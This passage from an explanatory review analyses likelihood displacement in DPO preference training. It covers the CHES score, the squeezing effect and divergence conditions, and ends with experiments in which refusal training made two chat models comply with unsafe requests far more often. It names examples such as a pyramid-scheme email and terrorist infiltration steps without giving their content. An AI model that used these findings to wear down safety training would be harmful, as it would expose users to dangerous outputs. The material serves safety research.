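Computing all these coefficients for a dataset would be laborious, so Razin and colleagues set every one of them to 1. The sums then collapse into the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score. If $S^+$ is the sum of all hidden embeddings of the preferred response and $S^-$ is the same sum for the dispreferred one, then

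$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-) = \langle S^+, S^-\rangle - \|S^+\|^2.$$

A higher score should mean more displacement. One pass of the model over the dataset is enough to score all pairs, without any training.

The sums grow with the number of tokens, so the score depends on length. Suppose $S^+$ is (3, 1), from two tokens. A dispreferred response of two tokens with the same sum gives a score of 10 − 10 = 0, while one of four tokens with the sum (6, 2) gives 20 − 10 = 10, even though its embeddings are the same on average. To remove this effect, the length-normalised score uses averages in place of sums:

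$$\overline{\text{CHES}}_x(y^+,y^-) = \frac{\langle S^+,S^-\rangle}{|y^+|\,|y^-|} - \frac{\|S^+\|^2}{|y^+|^2}$$

Both examples then score 0. Razin and colleagues used this second version to filter the data for their experiments on refusals.

### What the score leaves out

Setting the coefficients to 1 is a crude simplification. Razin and colleagues checked the signs for three models and two datasets and found that on average just over 69% of the coefficients were positive. For most of the rest, the score includes the effect with the wrong sign. They acknowledge that the negative share is "not negligible" but defend the simplification on the grounds that the score predicts displacement well in practice.

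The coefficients also differ in size. When the same token comes next at two positions, the coefficient is at most 0.02 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.9 at both, because there was little error to correct. It is at least 0.81 if the model gave the token a probability of 0.1 at both. The score weights the two cases equally, so predictable stretches of text count as much as the few tokens that most affect training.

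The CHES score also leaves out the unembeddings, which the theory uses to explain the No-over-Never result. When each answer is a single token, both answers have the same hidden embedding, that of the prompt. $S^+$ and $S^-$ are then equal, so the score is 0 for every such pair, including both No over Never and Yes over No. The theory therefore has two notions of similarity, one between the unembeddings of single words and another between the hidden embeddings of whole responses. The score's success on long responses supports the second but is only indirect evidence for the first.

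The score is also a slightly odd measure of similarity. Two identical responses score 0, which is not the maximum, and swapping the preferred and dispreferred responses usually changes the score. It is better described as measuring whether the dispreferred response extends further than the preferred one in the preferred one's direction.

### The percentile test

To test the score, Razin and colleagues took 5,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback and the 9,691 human-labelled pairs of AlpacaFarm, leaving out pairs with very long prompts or empty texts. For each model, they scored all pairs and formed five subsets of 512. These held the pairs with the lowest scores, the highest scores, and scores around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They then trained the model with DPO on each subset separately and measured the change in the average log probability of that subset's preferred responses.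 Each training run made one pass over the 512 pairs in batches of 32, for a total of 16 steps. They did each UltraFeedback run three times.

On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by CHES score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement in every model shown. The log probability of preferred responses fell a lot in the subsets with the highest scores and rose in those with the lowest. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm, with IPO as the loss, and with the learning rate multiplied by five or halved.

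Two other measures failed to order the subsets by displacement. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, relative to their length. This is the kind of similarity that *Smaug* had stressed. The other was the inner product of only the last hidden embeddings of the two responses. In almost all the subsets formed with these measures, the preferred responses became more likely, and the few decreases were small.

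A measure unrelated to displacement splits a dataset more or less at random, so the subsets it selects should resemble ordinary samples of UltraFeedback. Most of these subsets showed no displacement. In this set-up, the fall in the preferred responses' likelihood seems to come from a minority of pairs with high scores, and the gains from the other pairs outweigh it. However, the training was gentle, and a longer run or a higher learning rate could change the balance.

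The test used the length-dependent version of the score, and length may explain part of the score's success. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive. When nearly every term is positive, a longer dispreferred response raises the score. High-scoring pairs did often have a longer dispreferred response, and low-scoring pairs a longer preferred one. According to the theory, this is a real effect and not a flaw, since each extra token of the dispreferred response further lowers the preferred response's probability. But simply comparing the lengths of the two responses might have ordered the subsets nearly as well, and Razin and colleagues did not include that measure in their comparison. The outcome also depends on length, because a response's log probability is a sum over its tokens, so it can increase more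 for a long response.

Still, a perfect ordering in several models and on two datasets is strong evidence that the score measures something real. This evidence concerns only the first of the four questions about large models, whether preferred responses lose probability. Razin and colleagues did not use this test to find out what the models wrote instead.

### Later evidence

Work from 2025 and 2026 bears on the score mostly indirectly, through other ways of measuring how similar two responses are.

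Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, sorted UltraFeedback pairs by the gap between an AI judge's ratings of the two responses. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three gap sizes. The narrower the gap, the worse the model did on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Pang and colleagues link this result to displacement, and it fits that account. But a narrow gap also means the label is less reliable, and unreliable labels would harm training even if no preferred response lost probability.

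*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* discusses CHES but uses a criterion that is easier to compute. It drops pairs whose two responses differ by at most 3 in log probability under the reference model. Across four models with seven or eight billion parameters, this changed the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by only −0.30 to +0.33 percentage points. The paper concludes that the criterion is an imperfect proxy for ambiguity. Two responses can be equally probable without being alike, so the result does not count against CHES, but it suggests that not every convenient measure of similarity finds the harmful pairs.

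Others have found related behaviour in reinforcement learning. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a question and makes each more or less likely depending on how its score compares with the rest of the group. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that correct answers often lose probability under GRPO or barely gain any, and calls this lazy likelihood displacement. This definition is looser than the one for DPO because it includes small gains.

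*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) examines the two most affected training examples in a model that learns to answer questions with a search engine. In one, the correct and incorrect attempts are almost identical until the end, where one answers "North Queensland Cowboys" and the other only "North Queensland". The penalty for the wrong attempt therefore falls on tokens whose embeddings are nearly the same as those in the right one, as the theory predicts. In the other example, the wrong attempt starts with a long and improbable passage of reasoning, and the paper attributes the effect to that passage's length and low probability. The unnormalised CHES score also rises with length, but it does not reflect low probability, which enters the formulas only through coefficients that the score sets to 1. Two examples are too few to show how common either pattern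 is.

Gradient entanglement is a competing way to formalise the overlap between responses. It compares the whole gradients of the two responses, not just their hidden embeddings. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lists it alongside CHES.

### Where the theory stops

The theorems all describe the rate of change at a single moment. To predict how a run ends, one would have to follow the vectors through all of training, and the direction of change can shift along the way. In the toy case with fixed unembeddings, the hidden embedding keeps moving towards agreement and Yes gets nearly all of the probability, but in the OLMo-1B runs the gain for Yes soon faded. The theory explains the early rise but does not predict whether or when it will reverse.

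The formulas also do not depend on the architecture, or directly on the number of parameters. A larger model can differ only through its vectors and probabilities, which have to be measured. Razin and colleagues measured them in models with one to eight billion parameters. They list the role of the architecture as a question for future work, and say that filtering by CHES still needs to be tested in general instruction following.

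The biggest gap in this explanation is where the lost probability goes when answers are long. Razin and colleagues have a formula for how the log probability of any other response changes. The change depends on the unembedding of that response's first token, as in Theorem 2, and on the inner products between its hidden embeddings and those of the two responses in the pair, again weighted by coefficients between −2 and 2. The coefficients are mostly positive for the preferred response, but Razin and colleagues found it hard to assess even their typical sign for an arbitrary response. Either a harmful answer or a harmless rewording could therefore gain the most probability. A high CHES score is a reason to expect the preferred response to lose probability, but it can't be used to predict whether the loss will be benign or catastrophic.

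## Other explanations, and what they predict for larger models

Razin and colleagues' theory is one of several explanations for likelihood displacement. Some of the others also examine a single training step, while the rest compare the starting model with the model that minimises the loss. The explanations differ on the cause and on where the lost probability is expected to go. None of their theorems contains the number of parameters, but most depend on quantities that could change as models grow.

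### A fall that follows from supervised fine-tuning

The argument in *From r to Q* starts from an identity. Sample responses from the reference model and average their implicit rewards under the trained model. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big),$$

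where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. So as soon as training has changed the model at all, the responses that the reference model tends to write must have lost log probability on average.

The average log ratio can be negative even when the preferred response becomes more likely. In outcome A of the three-response example, the preferred response's probability rose from 0.50 to 0.80, but the average log ratio is 0.5 × log 1.6 + 0.4 × log 0.2 + 0.1 × log 1.2 = −0.39, because the fall in the dispreferred response outweighs the gains in the other two.

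The likelihood of the preferred responses is guaranteed to fall only in the special case mentioned earlier, in which SFT has made the reference model match their distribution exactly, so that averaging over the model's responses is the same as averaging over the preferred ones. Developers come close to this case when they run SFT on the preferred responses alone before DPO. *From r to Q* concludes that DPO shifts probability from all the data to "extrapolated responses", which could lead to over-fitting.

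The paper's own runs fit the argument. Its summarisation model showed the fall after SFT, but without SFT the average implicit reward had no clear trend and the rewards of preferred responses stayed above zero. In practice, though, SFT never matches the distribution exactly, so DPO can still raise the probability of a preferred response that remains too unlikely after SFT. The identity also can't explain why preferred answers became less likely in Razin and colleagues' single-prompt experiments, even in models that had skipped SFT.

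The identity is silent on which responses gain. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived a formula that helps here. If preferred and dispreferred responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\Big(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\Big)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

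With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10. A response that is twice as common among preferred responses as among dispreferred ones gets a factor of 1,024, while one that is 1.5 times as common gets only 58. Raters tend to like both, yet the second's probability relative to the first falls by a factor of about 18. If training worked this way, much displacement would be benign, with good responses losing probability to better ones. However, a real dataset usually has one pair per prompt, which is too little data to usefully estimate the frequency ratio for almost any response.

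### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) attributes the displacement to the push against the dispreferred response. If a step only pushes down one answer $y^-$, and the model's logits can move freely, the logit of $y^-$ falls by $\eta(1-\pi(y^-))$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and the logit of every other answer $z$ rises by $\eta\,\pi(z)$. The logits of answers that are already likely therefore rise the most. The table shows one step with $\eta = 1$, first with an unlikely dispreferred answer and then with a likely one.

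| | Most likely other answer | Preferred | Another answer | Dispreferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlikely dispreferred answer, before | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| After | 0.714 | 0.160 | 0.114 | 0.013 |
| Likely dispreferred answer, before | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.525 |
| After | 0.439 | 0.120 | 0.088 | 0.354 |

In the first case the dispreferred answer loses only 0.037, but the most likely answer gains 0.114. The rest of that gain comes from the preferred answer and the remaining one, although nothing directly lowered the probability of either. In the second case the dispreferred answer has plenty of probability to lose, and all the other answers gain.

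Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For one-token answers, they prove that the probability of the answer that training pushes down always falls, and that the probability of the most likely other answer always rises. They also describe two trends. Squeezing is stronger when the model concentrates its probability on few answers and when the dispreferred answer is unlikely to begin with. Such unlikely answers are typical of off-policy data, meaning responses that humans or other models wrote.

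The table leaves out the upward push on the preferred answer, which is a serious omission for one-token answers. Adding an equal upward push cancels the $\eta\,\pi(z)$ terms exactly, and in the first case the preferred answer would then rise from 0.20 to 0.41. Razin and colleagues object on this basis that the preferred token cannot lose probability when the hidden embedding is fixed.

Squeezing can have a larger effect in long responses. Once the two responses diverge, the model predicts each next token from different preceding text, so the upward and downward pushes no longer cancel at each position. The downward push can then affect the preferred response through shared weights. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in this setting and leave detailed analysis to future work.

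Their experiments do support the idea that probability concentrates on what the model already favours. They trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of many kinds of response. All became less likely during DPO, and the probability of ChatGPT's rewordings of the preferred response fell faster than that of the preferred response itself.

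To find out what gained probability, Ren and Sutherland took the model's most likely next token at every position in the preferred response. The total log probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, so the model had become much more certain of its top choices. But each token continues a different part of a fixed text, and together they need not form a sentence, so the figure does not show what the model would write for a user. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the sharper distribution could encourage repeated phrases.

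They also changed the supposed cause, the low probability of the dispreferred responses before DPO, by including those responses in SFT. The probabilities of other responses then fell more slowly during DPO, and those of the top tokens rose more slowly, as the account predicts. This is better evidence than the curves alone, though the extra SFT also changed the starting model in other ways.

Later papers add detail to this account. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to prediction errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, links squeezing to "easy negatives". These are dispreferred responses that the model already separates well from preferred ones but that still produce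 large, noisy updates.

The downward push may also improve generalisation. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examined the two halves of the DPO loss separately and suggests that the negative half may be part of why DPO generalises better than SFT. If so, a developer who removed that half to suppress squeezing could lose some of that advantage.

### Missing normalisation and outlier tokens

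Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, attribute likelihood displacement to the absence of the normalising term $Z(x)$ from the DPO loss. They argue that the loss therefore does nothing to keep the rewards properly scaled, and that the few responses in the data contain too little information to determine the scale.

In their example, a reference model assigns likelihoods of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to responses A, B and C, and the only training pair prefers B to A. DPO may lower the likelihoods of both A and B while leaving C at 0.3. Rescaling the likelihoods to sum to one then raises C's probability, although C never appeared in the data.

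This can't literally happen inside a language model, because the softmax already makes the probabilities add up to one, as Im and colleagues acknowledge. The example is better read as restating the gap in the loss that outcomes A and B show. That gap explains why the pair's total probability can fall, but not why it falls more often than it rises.

Im and colleagues' measurements are more informative. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, the log probabilities of most tokens had changed by less than 2.5 in either direction. But the largest drop within a response was typically about 10, which makes that token about 22,000 times less likely. A single drop of this size can outweigh small gains on many other tokens, so a response's log probability can fall a lot even when the probabilities of most of its tokens hardly change. Im and colleagues take this to be why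 DPO can improve a model's answers while making the preferred responses less likely.

Whether such a drop is harmless depends on the token. If its probability falls from 0.001 to almost zero, users will see little difference, but a fall from 0.9 to almost zero changes the answer from that point on. If that token begins a refusal, the change could be dangerous. A distribution of log-probability changes does not distinguish these cases.

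Im and colleagues argue that unlikely tokens dominate the update, since the gradient of a log probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself. For a softmax, however, the numerator shrinks along with the denominator, so the gradient with respect to the logits is never longer than √2. Rare tokens still count for more than predictable ones, but only within that limit. A token with almost no probability gets an update roughly 100 times as long as one with a probability of 0.99, but at most about three times as long as one with a probability of 0.5.

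### Conditions on the divergence

Pipano and colleagues trace displacement to the penalty for leaving the reference model. Their framework replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a more general one,

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big),$$

where each choice of the function $f$ gives a different loss. The Kullback–Leibler divergence corresponds to $f(t) = t\log t$.

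They set two conditions on $f$. The first is that its slope goes to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero (assuming the slope has a limit there). The best model then never assigns any response zero probability, which is necessary to turn the original objective into a DPO-style loss. The second, meant to resist displacement, is that $f$ has its minimum at $t = 1$ or above.

Ordinary DPO fails the second condition, since $t\log t$ is smallest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37, where its value is negative. The penalty on a response in the data therefore becomes a bonus if the model cuts that response to 37% of its reference probability. If the penalty applies to all responses, the model gains nothing overall, because other responses must become more probable and their penalties at least cancel the bonus. But the same DPO loss also follows from a restricted objective that penalises only responses in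 the dataset. Under that objective, the model can move the freed probability to responses outside the dataset without any penalty.

Their Lemma 2 turns this into a bound. Suppose that for each prompt, some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as every response in it, which is plausible when the data contain only two responses per prompt. Then in every optimal model under the restricted objective, each response in the pair has at most 37% of its reference probability. The exact share is $e^{(r-\hat r)/\beta-1}$, where $r$ is the reward of the response and $\hat r$ is the highest reward outside the data. With β at 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.1, the share is 14%.

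The optimum moves the lost probability to whichever responses outside the preference data have the highest implicit reward. Only the data constrain this reward, and they barely constrain it for responses they don't include, so a bad response could have a high reward simply because no preference pair ranks it below another response.

Pipano and colleagues tested a loss based on $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at 1. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts for four epochs. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch of DPO, 99.6% kept losing probability in each of the next three. With the new loss, 4.2% did. Preferred responses still lost probability on average, though much less than with DPO, so meeting the second condition doesn't prevent displacement. Pipano and colleagues claim only that the condition is necessary, and note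 that their theory describes optimal models and doesn't cover the path training takes.

### Two directions and two weights

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, bring many losses into one formula. Let $s_w$ be the gradient of the preferred response's log probability with respect to the model's weights, and $s_l$ the same gradient for the dispreferred response. For any loss that depends only on these two log probabilities, a training step on the pair moves the weights along $d_w s_w - d_l s_l$. The choice of loss affects only the two numbers $d_w$ and $d_l$. For very small steps, the log probability of the preferred response then changes at the rate

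$$d_w\|s_w\|^2 - d_l\,\langle s_w, s_l\rangle .$$

The first term directly raises the probability of the preferred response. The second lowers it, because training also pushes down the dispreferred response, whose gradient overlaps with that of the preferred one. DPO always has $d_w = d_l$, so the preferred response's probability falls exactly when $\langle s_w, s_l\rangle$ exceeds $\|s_w\|^2$.

Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Under DPO, the preferred response becomes less likely when $\rho\,\|s_l\| > \|s_w\|$. This can't happen if the gradients are equally long, however close their directions are. If ρ is 0.8, it happens only when the dispreferred response's gradient is more than 1.25 times as long as the preferred one's.

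Chen and colleagues use the ratio $d_w/d_l$ to define a "disentanglement band", the range in which the preferred response does not fall and the dispreferred one does not rise:

$$\rho\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}\;\le\;\frac{d_w}{d_l}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}\qquad(\rho>0).$$

Both responses become less likely when the ratio is below the band and more likely when it is above. If ρ is 0.8 and the dispreferred gradient is 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, the band runs from 1.2 to 1.875. DPO's ratio of 1 is below that, so both responses become less likely.

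Chen and colleagues trained models of 410 million to 7 billion parameters and found that the gradients of the two responses usually overlapped. In Pythia-2.8B, DPO and IPO often lowered the probability of both responses, while CPO, a loss with an extra weight on preferred responses, could raise both. When they rescaled the two pushes during training to stay near the middle of the band, the preferred response more often kept its probability while the dispreferred one became less likely. This is fairly direct evidence that the balance between the pushes matters, but weaker evidence about harm, because they tracked only the two responses in each pair and not which others gained probability.

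The formula describes one pair at one moment and was not proposed as a forecast of whole runs, but it suggests why a fall in the preferred response's likelihood can reinforce itself. As DPO makes the dispreferred response less likely, the model's prediction errors on it grow, which tends to make its gradient larger and increase the drag on the preferred response. That could explain why nearly all the falls that Pipano and colleagues saw in Llama-3-8B-Instruct persisted. Falls do not persist this often in every model, however. In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, trained on UltraFeedback, only 36% of the preferred responses whose likelihood fell in the first epoch kept falling through the fourth.

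### Where the accounts agree and conflict

The accounts of Chen and colleagues and of Razin and colleagues are related, because the quantity that decides the sign of the change under DPO, $\langle s_w,s_l\rangle-\|s_w\|^2$, has the same form as the CHES score, with gradients in place of sums of hidden embeddings. CHES can therefore be seen as an easily computed approximation to the exact condition for a single pair, and squeezing as one way the drag term becomes large.

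None of the accounts requires mislabelled data, but they differ on the role of SFT. *From r to Q* treats the fall as a consequence of fitting the preferred responses beforehand, while in the other accounts SFT can at most make it worse. Ren and Sutherland found that longer SFT led to a steeper fall during DPO. This result is consistent with both views, because longer SFT brings the reference model closer to the preferred responses and also makes its predictions more peaked. Running SFT on other good responses to the same prompts, until the model's predictions are equally peaked, would separate these two effects.

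The two explanations also differ on which preference pairs are dangerous. A dispreferred response that is very unlikely and quite unlike the preferred one should cause strong squeezing, but its CHES score may be low. A likely dispreferred response that closely resembles the preferred one should cause little squeezing, but its CHES score may be high. None of these papers reports training on all four combinations of high or low similarity and high or low probability, which would be a simple way to compare the two predictions.

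A third test is which answers gain probability. For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues rank the gains by how well each answer's unembedding aligns with the update, whatever its current probability. The squeezing explanation instead favours the answer that was already most likely. Comparing the gains in a single-prompt run with the starting probabilities would show which explanation predicts better.

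A theorem by Pan and colleagues conflicts with all of this. It states that a gradient step on the DPO loss does not change the probability of a high-reward response that never appears in the data. If this held for every response outside the data, the total probability of the two responses in a prompt's only pair would stay constant. The preferred response would then gain whatever the dispreferred one lost, and displacement could not occur. The observed falls in the probability of preferred responses rule this out for real models, where all responses depend on the same weights and their probabilities must sum to one. It is safer to read the theorem as a warning that DPO gives no direct signal in favour of good responses missing from the data.

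### What greater size should change

In the table, the middle column gives what the authors state and the last column is inference from it.

| Account | What the authors state | Effect of greater size (inference) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fit to preferred responses | Preferred responses must fall if the reference model matches their distribution | Stronger, if larger models fit the SFT data more closely |
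| Squeezing | Stronger with peaked predictions and unlikely dispreferred responses | Stronger on the same off-policy data, if larger models are more confident |
| Missing normalisation | The loss holds too little information about unseen responses | None |
| Outlier tokens | A few tokens account for much of the fall | Slightly weaker, if fewer tokens surprise a larger model |
| Divergence conditions | The best model under the restricted objective cuts both responses to 37% or less | None on the bound, but larger models may get closer to the optimum |
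| Two weights | Preferred responses fall if the drag exceeds the direct push | Unclear, because it depends on how the gradients change |

On balance, these inferences point towards a fall that persists in larger models and may grow, but they are weak because each depends on an assumption that the papers did not test across model sizes. The last row is compatible with either a larger or a smaller fall. A larger model might represent a good and a bad response more distinctly, which would reduce the overlap between their gradients, but no theorem shows that this must happen.

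How developers collect their data could matter more than model size. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that squeezing should weaken when the responses come from the model in training, because the dispreferred response is then less likely to be improbable. The KL argument is also weaker in this case. If both responses in each pair are sampled from the reference model, the average log-probability over all responses has to fall, but that of the preferred ones can rise as long as that of the dispreferred ones falls by more. A large model trained on its own responses could therefore show less displacement than a small one trained on responses from another source.

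Model size may also affect where the lost probability goes. Squeezing moves it to the model's most probable answer. In a capable model that has been through careful SFT, this answer is usually decent, so a stronger squeeze might do less harm but make responses more uniform. On prompts where the most probable answer is bad, squeezing would reinforce that fault, especially in a more confident model.

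The experiments behind these accounts cover models of up to about eight billion parameters and don't isolate the effect of size. Pipano and colleagues measured persistent falls in two models, with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, but the models came from different developers and were trained on different data. Models of equal size can also react very differently. The rescaling by Chen and colleagues raised the average benchmark score of Mistral-7B by 12 points and that of Qwen2.5-7B by only half a point. A cleaner comparison would use a family such as Pythia, whose models differ in size but share their pretraining data. It would apply the same DPO recipe at each size and measure gradient overlap, confidence and sampled answers.

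## Training models to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

It is usually hard to tell whether a long answer is as good as the one it displaced, but responses to unsafe requests are easier to judge because what mostly matters is whether the model refuses. Razin and colleagues used such requests to test whether displacement changes behaviour across hundreds of prompts. They trained two chat models with DPO solely to refuse unsafe requests, and afterwards both refused far less often, an effect they call unintentional unalignment. Their experiment is the closest thing so far to a controlled test of a whole-model effect, but later experiments with other kinds of training pairs had mixed or opposite results.

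### How the experiment worked

Razin and colleagues used the 450 basic prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should decline. They dropped 15 that lacked the human-labelled answers needed for a comparison and set aside 15% of the rest for testing. That left about 370 prompts for training and 65 for testing.

The models were Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned versions of two models from the single-prompt experiments. Both already refused most unsafe requests, and making a fairly safe model safer is a common task for developers. Each model answered every prompt twice, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred response. If both or neither were refusals, a small reward model called PairRM chose the preferred response (choosing at random gave similar results). DPO training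 then ran for one pass over the pairs, in batches of 32 (about 12 updates), with β set to 0.1.

The models refused so often that over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct twice declined, in slightly different words, to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but wrote the email after DPO. Gemma-2B-IT twice declined to outline how terrorists could infiltrate a government agency, but listed the steps after DPO.

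On the training prompts, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops were similar on the 65 test prompts, where sampling error could be about 12 percentage points either way, much less than either drop. A trade-off with helpfulness can't easily explain the result either, since Razin and colleagues didn't try to keep the models helpful.

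### Four ways of training on the same task

Razin and colleagues compared plain DPO with three alternatives. The first added an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the preferred response. The second used "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, each containing a refusal and an answer that complied. Various other models had written these responses, and people had labelled them. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, meaning the pairs whose two responses the model represents least alike.

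| Training | Pairs | Learning rate | Change in preferred log probability, Gemma | Change in preferred log probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain DPO | about 370 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell to 54.8% and 33.4% |
| DPO with SFT term | about 370 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | +20.2 | +28.6 | no drop |
| DPO on gold pairs | about 370 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | +54.6 | +24.9 | no drop |
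| DPO on filtered pairs | about 18 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose, by more than with the SFT term |

(The changes are averages over three runs. The numbers of pairs follow from the size of the benchmark.)

Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%. Above 15%, refusal rates dropped, as they had with the full dataset. Razin and colleagues also ran all four versions with IPO instead of DPO, and every change in log probability had the same sign as in the table.

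### How well displacement explains the drop

The comparison with the SFT term is the cleanest of the three, because only the loss differed from plain DPO. The pairs, the learning rate and the number of updates were the same. With the term added, the preferred responses gained probability instead of losing it, and the drop in refusals disappeared. This is the kind of evidence needed to answer the fourth question about large models, whether displacement is the cause. However, most of the preferred responses were refusals, so the SFT term also trained the models directly to refuse. Razin and colleagues also chose the weight of the term that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. The term might therefore have made up for damage that had some other cause. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also found that an SFT term largely suppressed the fall in the probability of preferred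 responses, but it did not test whether the fall would appear without the term.

Razin and colleagues also trained the models only on pairs in which both responses were refusals. Nothing in these pairs favours complying with an unsafe request, but the preferred refusals still became less probable and refusal rates dropped, as they had with the full dataset. This is strong evidence that the content of the data did not cause the drop. The result is closely similar to the No-over-Never result.

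A second run, on only the pairs in which both answers complied, is harder to explain. The refusal rate dropped there too. But if pushing down one refusal drags other refusals down with it, then pushing down a harmful answer should drag down other harmful answers and leave more probability for refusals. One possible reason why this did not happen is that the preferred response in such a pair is itself harmful, so the data do favour compliance. Another is that almost any training at this learning rate erodes refusals. Razin and colleagues cite earlier work in which supervised fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data made models less safe, and their learning rate here was 50 times the one in their earlier experiments. (They had chosen the highest rate at which the loss still ended lower than it began.)

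Pairs with two compliant answers were probably not rare. If Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused as often while generating the pairs as it did when evaluated, at least a fifth of its pairs contained two compliant answers and fewer than a tenth contained one compliant answer and one refusal. So some of the drop in refusals in the main run may have come from the content of the training data.

Filtering raised refusals but didn't stop displacement. In Gemma-2B-IT, the log probability of the preferred responses fell by 45.7, which is about three quarters of the fall under plain DPO and makes a typical response roughly 10²⁰ times less likely. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the fall under plain DPO varied so much between runs (the standard deviation was 22.1) that it's not clearly larger than the fall after filtering. Since refusals rose after filtering, much of the lost probability must have gone to refusals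 worded differently. Razin and colleagues define this as benign displacement, and what happened under plain DPO as catastrophic. The size of the fall is therefore a poor predictor of harm here, as it was in the single-prompt experiments.

The make-up of the pairs may explain the difference. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have the lowest CHES scores, so the filter mostly kept those. DPO makes the harmful answer less likely in these pairs, but in a pair of two refusals it makes one of the refusals less likely, which can also lower the probability of similar refusals.

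The filter also shortened training. Eighteen pairs are fewer than one batch, so a single pass over them amounts to about one update, compared with 12 for the full dataset. Keeping 15% of the pairs means about two updates. Refusals may therefore have dropped when more than 15% remained partly because training was longer. Training on a random 5% of the pairs would separate the effect of which pairs were kept from the effect of training length, but this was not one of the four versions. A shorter run could explain why the damage was smaller, but not why refusals rose above their starting level.

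The runs on gold pairs also used a fifth of the learning rate of the other runs, which confounds the comparison. With that caveat, the results bear on the disagreement between the squeezing effect and CHES. Squeezing should be severe for the gold pairs, because other models wrote the answers, yet these pairs caused no displacement, while the models' own answers caused a lot. This fits the view that displacement comes from pairs whose two answers are similar.

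### Where the result applies

For this one setting, the experiment provides fairly good evidence on the first two questions about large models. Preferred responses lost probability, and at least some of it went to harmful answers. The evidence on the third question is narrower because the test prompts, though new to the models, were all unsafe requests from the same benchmark as the training prompts. The main measurements don't cover ordinary questions, so they don't show a change in the model as a whole. The larger model had the larger drop, but two models provide little evidence about the effect of size.

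Razin and colleagues write that "we do not claim that this occurs universally", and call for work to find other settings in which displacement is catastrophic. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites the terrorism example to motivate its own training method, but that citation is not a replication.

### Safe answers paired with unsafe ones

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, found the opposite effect in eight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral NeMo 12B. They started from base models with no safety training, ran SFT on a general instruction dataset, and then ran DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 27,000 samples. Each pair they built from it had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe dispreferred one.

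The models gave unsafe answers to 37–42% of SORRY-Bench prompts before DPO and 3–6% afterwards. Unsafe answers also fell sharply in every model on three other sets of harmful prompts. Likelihood displacement still occurred. Cherednichenko and Klypa show that preferred responses became markedly less likely for Gemma-2-9B, whose share of unsafe SORRY-Bench answers dropped from 38.3% to 5.6%.

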